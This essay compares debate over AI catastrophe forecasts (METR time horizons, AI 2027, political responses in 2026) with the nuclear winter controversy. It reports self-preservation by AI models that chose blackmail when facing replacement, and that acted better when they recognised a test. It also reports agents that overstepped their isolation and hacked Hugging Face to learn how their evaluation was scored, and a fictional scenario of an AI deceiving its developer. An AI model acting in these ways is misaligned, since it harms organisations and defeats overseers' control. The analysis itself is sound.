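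One reply is that a government can't avoid judging the risk, because doing nothing also assumes that the risk is small enough to ignore, and low estimates are as unreliable as high ones. This is a good argument against complacency, but it doesn't make the estimates more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't claim that the risk is zero, object to using such estimates to justify burdensome restrictions and prefer measures that would help under many different futures.

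### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

Extrapolated measurements start from something firmer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a paper from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Contractors with about five years' relevant experience attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI system then tries every task several times. METR fits a curve that, in simplified form, is:

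*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the system can run on its own.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with a little over six months from 2019 to 2025.

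The trend has held up in some checks. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that this changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

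It is less clear whether the trend extends to work outside the test. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met the standard the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

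### How AI 2027 turns a trend into a catastrophe

The best-known attempt to project a catastrophe from such measurements is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain and supports it with separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, the speed of later progress, AI goals and security.

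In the story, OpenBrain develops a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, an AI that does the work of the best human programmers faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain uses many copies of it to speed up AI research, and the improved systems that result speed up research further. By the end of 2027 the company has superintelligence, AI better than the best humans at every mental task. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, and its AI deceives the company and kills everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and replaces the untrustworthy system, and humans survive, though a small committee ends up with enormous power.

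The numerical models behind *AI 2027* cover only the first part of its story, up to superintelligence. The deaths follow from judgements about what goals the AI would have and whether it could achieve them. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, recalls giving the AI's particular goal in the story perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance, because any specific goal is unlikely. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true exactly as told, though it may also make the story more convincing to readers.

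The title also suggested more confidence in the date than the forecasters had. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* gives their median dates for a superhuman coder as 2028, 2030 and 2033. One critic thought that a warning named after 2027 would be "falsified immediately before it is needed". An author replied in *Comments on AI 2027* that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year. That can be true even though the medians are later, because a forecast with a long tail of late dates peaks before its median. But few people who hear the title will know whether it refers to the most likely year or the median.

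### The assumption about growth

To date the superhuman coder, one version of the timeline model extended METR's trend until the horizon was long enough. The forecasters gave some probability to steady exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and some to faster growth, in which each doubling takes about 10 per cent less time than the one before. Starting from METR's latest figures of 27 hours and 3.6 months, the two assumptions give these results:

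| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 9 months | 9 months |
| One working year | 22 months | 17 months |
| Ten working years | 34 months | 23 months |
| A hundred working years | 46 months | 27 months |
| No finite length is enough | Never | 36 months |

In the last row, each doubling takes nine-tenths as long as the previous one, so infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. The model therefore projects superhuman coders within a few years for almost any starting horizon. An error of a factor of 2.3 in today's horizon would shift the dates in the middle column by only about four months, but choosing a different row shifts them by years.

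A central criticism in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer titotal, is that neither the data nor the stated reasons support the faster growth well. METR's own analysis favoured this objection at the time. It found that, for models released up to March 2025, steady exponential growth fitted much better than a curve that shoots up to infinity.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged some mistakes, paid titotal $500 and promised corrections, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Their main defence of faster growth is conceptual. A person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier for AI too. An AI that could do anything a person can do would have no finite horizon, so growth would have to speed up before then. Even if that is right, it doesn't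 show when growth would start to speed up. The drop in doubling time from over six months to 3.6 fits their view, but also fits a single switch to a faster steady trend.

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz partly defends the forecasters, arguing that the critic titotal demanded too close a match between their model and past data. But a model that doesn't match past data needs some other basis, and in December 2025 the forecasters added a notice that theirs "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

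In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in August that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon does. They added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

### Comparing the predictions with events

Unlike Sagan's forecast of nuclear winter, *AI 2027* made predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. Its authors graded those for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026):

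| | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a leading coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of the leading company, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest competitors | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They estimated that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. This average depends on how one groups the 15 predictions. Nearly half concerned computing power, and counting each prediction separately gives 75 per cent. The coding score started at 72, so it had risen by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. METR's horizons, however, had grown almost exactly as fast as a corrected version of the timeline model implied, though only two-thirds as fast as in a graph that the authors had shared and later found to contain an error.

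The forecasts have moved back and forth:

| Date of forecast | What the AI would do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Outperform the best programmers | Medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 |
| February 2026 | Fully automate coding | 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Fully automate coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Replace all human AI researchers | 2027 (all the authors) |

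When the dates moved later, the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which made a revised forecast sound like a postponed event. The dates moved earlier again in April, partly because a new model had impressed Kokotajlo and he reduced the horizon he thought necessary for automating coding from three years to one (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). If the horizon doubles every four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

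The November change was the largest, because replacing researchers is harder than automating their coding. The change relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team spent 11 weeks studying company data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

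Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast (two to the power 0.8 is 1.74), which would put reality five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4 per cent even under their most aggressive model.

The evidence may be right, but it is a narrow base for so large a revision. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Using 1.4 in the same calculation gives an AI contribution of only 1.3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the most important step.

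Other evidence suggests a later date. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with what OpenAI and Google report about AI on their own staff's work. From benchmarks, Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours at a success rate of 80 per cent, which is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. He probably overstates the gap, because METR measured a horizon of about 27 hours at a success rate of only 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is always shorter. A constant 133-fold gap would delay the forecast by seven doublings, or about two years at METR's pace. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would delay the forecast further.

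Sceptics have also had to revise their views. A team at the forecasting company FutureSearch, whose median in 2025 was 2033, had expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention to slow progress. A year later one of its members wrote that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close". In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year already felt much too low. By November METR's figure was 27 hours, which suggests her January forecast was better than her March correction, although the comparison is loose because the tasks had changed.

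None of these results tests the prediction of catastrophe. Revenue and coding scores show whether the scenario's early events are happening on schedule, but not whether a superintelligent AI would want to harm people.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because inventing something is much faster than reorganising work around it. Hospitals, banks and governments adopt new tools slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, which gives people time to notice problems and fix them. They also distinguish an AI's abilities from the power people give it. They doubt that intelligence alone would let a system take over, and want governments to make society more resilient instead of trying to restrict access to powerful AI.

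*AI 2027* is compatible with much of this about hospitals, because its scenario needs rapid adoption only within the AI company itself, which can use a new model on the day it finishes training. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether AI can automate AI research, and the evidence on that conflicts. METR's findings at Anthropic favour *AI 2027*, while Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google favour Narayanan and Kapoor.

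In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint article. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built AI that could do nearly everything people can, and that such AI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagree mostly about whether it will arrive soon.

### What tests and incidents show

Some steps in the projected path to AI catastrophe now have experimental evidence behind them. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces where the model faced replacement or had orders that conflicted with the company's plans. Many of them resorted to blackmail, in up to 96 per cent of runs. This shows that widely used training methods don't reliably prevent harmful choices, but the researchers deliberately left few harmless options, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such choices would occur in ordinary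 use.

In one version of the experiment, Anthropic's model chose blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning, but in only 6.5 per cent of the runs where it treated the situation as a test. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test may look safer in the laboratory than it is. A sceptic could reply that a model's behaviour in a fictional crisis is little evidence of what it would do in a real one.

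A similar incident happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored.

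The incident shows that agents can exceed their limits, cooperate in large numbers and damage a real organisation without being told to attack it. Before 2026, people had to argue that this was possible. The agents' motive also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that training for high scores can produce a system that pursues the score in ways its developers don't want. But the agents wanted to know how a test was marked, which is very different from wanting lasting power, and they did not show that they could survive a determined effort to stop them.

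Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender (2026), two prominent critics of the AI industry, argue in *「超知能」近づく？* that the hacking instead showed poor security, and that talk of a "rogue model" shifts blame from a company to its product. They are right that the company was responsible for containing its agents. But while poor security explains why the attack succeeded, it doesn't explain why the agents attempted it.

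Like the wildfires that carried smoke into the stratosphere, the incident tests some links at a small scale. Researchers could estimate how much more soot a war would produce than the fires did, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which each additional unit means the same improvement, as each additional degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, nobody can say how close the agents of July 2026 were to causing a catastrophe.

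### The official assessment

Governments have their own assessment, the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026. More than 100 experts produced it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries. Its role resembles that of the SCOPE study of nuclear winter. According to Axios, the report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

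The experts gave no probability of catastrophe and no date. They thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue or accelerate sharply, which is consistent with both *AI 2027* and its critics. They also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluations may miss dangerous abilities. They said policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because early action may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. Teller and Sagan had argued over the same choice in 1984.

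The National Research Council published numbers in 1985 to show which uncertainties mattered most. The AI experts had less reason to publish numbers because they had no calculation in which to vary the inputs. Their conclusion about current systems will also become outdated much faster than a conclusion about smoke. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and the Hugging Face break-in happened six months later.

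In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

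## Campaigns on AI catastrophe compared with the nuclear winter campaign

Few people have read a forecast of AI catastrophe, just as few Americans in 1983 had read the TTAPS paper in *Science*. Most have heard of the idea through open letters, news stories and politicians' reactions. The AI campaign had no single calculation to announce, so it began with a statement.

### From one sentence to a proposed ban

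In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed. They declared that preventing AI from wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it.

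Later campaigners made the statement sound stronger. ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, says on its campaign page that top experts consider the extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The signatories had compared the priority the two risks should get, which leaves open whether the risks are equally large. Sagan similarly strengthened the biologists' phrase "cannot be excluded" when he wrote of a "real possibility" of extinction.

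In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, organised a call to ban developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. A newsletter headline in the institute's *Our content* gives more than 65,000 signatories by 1 November. They wanted proof of safety before companies went on, unlike Teller, who had wanted proof that nuclear winter was a danger before governments acted.

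The institute had already drawn encouragement from the response to nuclear winter. In *X-risk News of the Week*, Conn (2016) credited fear of nuclear winter with helping to cut nuclear arsenals, although historians have found little firm evidence that it did.

ControlAI takes the demand to legislators. By its own undated count, it has briefed more than 100 lawmakers, won the support of more than 60 British parliamentarians and presented a draft bill to the prime minister's office. One supporter is Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. These figures are evidence that the group can get meetings, but not that it has changed policy.

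### Washington calls it a hoax and London proposes a compact

The warnings intensified in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Researchers at Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill humanity within a decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", according to Axios. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that slowing down would be worth the drawbacks and asked the government to help with international coordination.

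President Donald Trump responded two days later. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had also suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop". Critics of nuclear winter had similarly blamed Madison Avenue and the KGB. Such charges may discredit a campaign, but they don't help establish whether the danger is real.

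Trump softened his tone in November. "I don't mind guardrails," he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

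News organisations differ on the wording of Trump's next sentence. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, gives the phrase as "robust regulation". The wording matters because a president who opposes only globalist regulation could still sign a strict American law. In either version, Trump had moved close to Weinberger's 1985 position, accepting that a danger existed but not seeing it as a reason to change course.

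The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took the warnings more seriously. On 30 November he said the world was nearing a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute had advised that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

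Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs it in 2027. Governments would commit to keeping AI under human control, making developers open about risks and incidents, letting independent experts check their work, and ensuring that AI serves the public (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). None of these commitments would prohibit superintelligence. Burnham cited conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. ControlAI's briefings may have helped prepare Parliament for the idea, but Burnham's account contains no evidence of this.

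### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In 1984 *Nature*'s editor wanted some discussion of nuclear winter to wait. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The 2024 essay *Big bang, low bar* replies with a familiar rule of risk management: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This rule is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't answer the complaint that such discussion draws attention away from harms like biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

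Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI threatening humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

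Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about extinction differed from those of the control group:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference | Clear after correction for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
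| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI can cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Present harms are likely | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Present harms would matter | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Almost |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven results on present harms suggests distraction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Its figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

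The title is still broader than the evidence, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, while a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulation.

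*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses how technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation. It also considers the claim that extinction warnings fuel hype and investment in AI. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the interest and investment, and the faster development that followed made people more worried about extinction.

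In November 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues, who include staff of the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, argued that extinction warnings had not led to sustained public mobilisation. They suggested that this was because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and saw no connection between the warnings and their own lives. Their tests of different messages supported talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They wrote before the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed what people find believable.

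By contrast, Agar and Vilaça's *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (2025) treats superintelligence as a threat that attracts attention unusually well. Both descriptions could be right if the subject fascinates people without making them act.

### Where the two campaigns differ

| | Nuclear winter in the 1980s | AI catastrophe in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
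| Who warns | Mostly scientists who did not build the weapons | Academics, campaigners and the companies building the technology |
| Best-understood part | What soot does once it is high in the air | What current systems can do |
| Partial tests | Volcanoes, fires and other analogues | Experiments on AI systems, and incidents |
| Harm to whoever acts | Smoke would reach the attacker | Loss of control would reach the developer, but so would a rival's mistake |
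| Cost of restraint | Possibly weaker deterrence | Lost benefits, and perhaps a rival's lead |
| What a rival state can check | The physics, and many of the weapons | Released models, but little of what companies keep private |

The largest difference, which the table omits, is that nuclear winter was a further consequence of an event almost everyone already feared. Anyone who rejected Sagan's theory still had good reason to avoid a nuclear war. AI campaigners must first establish that someone will build a system far beyond human abilities, and then that people would lose control of it with disastrous results.

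Sagan could take the danger of war as common ground and argue only about what would follow, while campaigners on AI also have to argue that people will build the powerful systems they warn about. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate shows how much this adds to the argument. The first two of his six steps, that people could build such systems and would want to, have a combined probability of 52 per cent. The other four, which lead from there to catastrophe, have a combined probability of about 10 per cent.

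Progress since 2021 has made the first part easier to argue. On the second part, ControlAI asserts that no method exists for controlling AI smarter than people. The AI Security Institute's advice is more cautious, and it gives good reason not to rely on present methods with stronger systems. But the advice doesn't show that those systems would try to harm anyone, just as ignorance about how cities burn doesn't show that the smoke would reach the stratosphere.

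### Warnings from the people who build it

The TTAPS scientists did not make bombs, and the Livermore weapons scientists who also calculated severe cooling had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. A warning from an AI company is harder to interpret because it could hurt or help the company. It may bring regulation and frighten investors, and American shares slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay. But calling a product powerful enough to threaten humanity also advertises it, and strict rules might burden smaller competitors more.

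Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant to cast doubt on their motives, but such calls could equally be a sign that they believe what they are saying. Critics ask why they keep building AI if they do believe it. A common answer is that less careful rivals would take the lead if they stopped. Weinberger reasoned similarly when he accepted that nuclear winter was possible and concluded that the United States had to stay strong. Companies may hold this view sincerely, but if all of them act on it, none will stop.

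Some people who warn of AI catastrophe have no AI product to sell. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's evaluations of dangerous capabilities before leaving the company, says AI developers are not on track to solve critical safety problems. Former insiders may still have grievances or loyalties, so judging their evidence is safer than judging their motives.

TTAPS was more open than Anthropic. It printed enough of its inputs for outsiders to find weaknesses, while Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment.

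### Tests that arrive before the catastrophe

Researchers can run an experiment on an AI system thousands of times, but they cannot repeat the burning of Hiroshima to measure its soot. They can also track AI capabilities as they grow, so a government could set a condition in advance, such as requiring an outside review once AI can do most AI research by itself. Sagan's threshold for nuclear winter could not serve as such a condition, because by his count the superpowers had crossed it decades earlier, and only a war could have shown whether it existed.

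Such a condition is only as reliable as the measurement used to check it. METR thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, so even people with access to a model may dispute whether it has crossed one. Capability is also only part of the danger, because a system able to automate research might be safe at one company and unsafe at another. The amount of sunlight a gram of soot absorbs, by contrast, doesn't depend on who started the fire.

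### Self-harm is a weaker deterrent in a race

Sagan's most useful argument for military planners was that a first strike would ruin the attacker. Loss of control over AI would also harm whoever built it, but that gives a developer less reason to hold back, because a company that stops building AI may fall behind its competitors. By contrast, a government that decided against a first strike did not make its opponent more likely to launch one.

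Suppose a company's leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that if they don't build it, there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will, with the same risk. By stopping alone, they would reduce the danger only from 10 to 9 per cent, and they would give up the benefits. If everyone stopped, the danger would disappear. These numbers are only an illustration, but the reasoning explains why ControlAI wants to stop anyone anywhere from creating superintelligence, and why Altman asked for international coordination.

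Stopping would also mean giving up more than cutting arsenals would have. Warheads were expensive and produced nothing that civilians could use, so the main drawback of deep cuts was a possible loss of deterrence. Burnham mentions benefits of AI, such as better health care, jobs and growth, alongside its risks. Supporters of a prohibition can reply that people would keep today's tools, much as Sagan would have left each superpower enough warheads to deter an attack. But a warhead is easy to define, and there is no agreement on where ordinary AI research ends and superintelligence begins. A ban could therefore be broad enough to block useful medicine, or so narrow that it might take effect too late.

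### What Beijing and Washington could verify

Soviet scientists could check nuclear winter with a borrowed climate model, because the physics of smoke is the same everywhere. The Soviet and American governments could also count many of each other's missiles by satellite, because silos have a recognisable shape. Chinese researchers can test any AI model that an American company releases and repeat published experiments on it, but they cannot examine a model the company keeps private. A ban would also be difficult to monitor, because a data centre looks much the same from above whatever its chips are computing.

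An essay published by CIRSD, a foreign policy research centre, gives two further reasons for doubt: the Soviet Union broke the treaty banning biological weapons, and private companies do most AI research. The essay rates a complete freeze about as likely to succeed as the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Courts and regulators can reach a company more easily than foreign inspectors can reach a secret state laboratory, which makes the second reason less discouraging, but this helps a government control only its own companies.

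At the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese president Xi Jinping urged both countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Soviet leaders also endorsed the warnings about nuclear winter, then used them against American policy without visibly changing their own. Xi may be more sincere than they were, and an offer to let foreign inspectors examine a Chinese AI laboratory would be convincing evidence of that.

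### Is AI more like nuclear winter than nuclear war?

In February 2024 Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack responded to the extinction statement with *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argued that comparing AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Zimmer had studied how political debate moved from the fallout scare of the 1950s to nuclear winter and global warming, according to Futurized's *Existential Risks* (2024).

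They preferred to compare AI with nuclear winter because it disrupts global systems through uncertain and complicated chains of effects. They gave examples that had already begun: AI-powered disinformation spreading distrust, social media algorithms increasing polarisation, and mass-produced fake images and text weakening people's shared sense of reality.

Part of the comparison works well, because both kinds of harm could spread to people who did not cause them, and the final toll would depend on how well trade, farming or government held up. Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden, decisive event, but Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that lesser disruptions might also accumulate until a society can no longer withstand them.

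A nuclear winter would begin with a war that might last only days, rather than accumulate in this way. Smoke from ordinary fires never builds up enough to cause one, because rain removes it within about a week, and only a huge amount sent up at once would overwhelm that process. If the comparison is exact, today's disinformation corresponds to an ordinary fire season, and Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack would have to show that its effects last or reinforce one another. Global warming fits their argument better, because carbon dioxide builds up for centuries.

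The history of nuclear winter also does little to correct all-or-nothing thinking, because Sagan based his own policy on an all-or-nothing threshold, which Thompson and Schneider argued against.

Unlike smoke, an AI system can also react to what people do about it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked around the limits set for them. If a more capable system did the same, defending against it would be more like fighting an opponent in a war than preparing for bad weather. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack wrote two years before the attack and may still be right about the harms they listed.

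The choice of comparison affects policy. People who expect harms to accumulate will want to protect elections, news and jobs now, while people who expect a sudden loss of control will want limits on the most capable systems. No analogy can show which is more likely, and both could happen.

### Lessons that may not transfer

Sagan would have lost little by waiting eight weeks for *Science* to publish the calculation, but AI campaigners who waited for a journal could lose much more. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so a paper that takes a year to appear will describe systems that companies have already replaced. Campaigners can publish their methods and data on the day they make a claim, but companies own much of the best evidence and can refuse to release it.

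A second lesson is to quote the middle of the range along with the worst case. This would have protected TTAPS and the biologists from some of the criticism they received. A range is useful when it comes from a calculation, because it shows which quantity to measure next. But estimates of the risk from AI rest mostly on judgement, and no single measurement would make them agree. An official could respond to estimates this far apart as Weinberger did, by treating every outcome as possible and keeping the existing policy.

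The nuclear ban treaty suggests that a campaign is stronger when it doesn't rest on one forecast. Besides nuclear winter, the treaty's supporters could point to survivors and to the limits of emergency aid. AI campaigners could also cite fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs, and ControlAI has campaigned against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings of people. But a law against deepfakes does nothing to keep a superintelligent system under control, whereas abolishing nuclear weapons would address every argument for the ban. A broad coalition on AI might break up after winning the smaller laws.

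Measures that make sense even if the forecast is wrong are the easiest to defend. In the 1980s these included research and counting the fires that a nuclear strike would start. For AI they include incident reports and independent checks, which Burnham has proposed. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that humanity gets only one attempt, an incident report would come too late. Governments may also adopt these measures instead of more drastic ones, as Congress did when it funded research on nuclear winter without ordering cuts in weapons.

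Nuclear winter became more credible when people with opposing interests checked it, and the UN panel now brings some of them together. Doing the same for AI is riskier because giving a rival full access to an advanced AI model could spread the capability that campaigners fear, whereas sharing a climate model is harmless. Inspectors might instead work inside the AI developer's offices, but they would then depend on the developer for what they saw.

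Sagan's mistake about Kuwait is a reason to be careful with predictions that the public can watch fail. But outsiders can check almost nothing in the AI argument except its short-term predictions, and a campaign that made none would be asking for a lot of trust. The period Amodei gave for agents able to take over the internet runs from March to September 2027. He was describing what agents might be capable of, so the warning would not be proved wrong if no takeover happened in that period, but opponents would probably treat it as proof.
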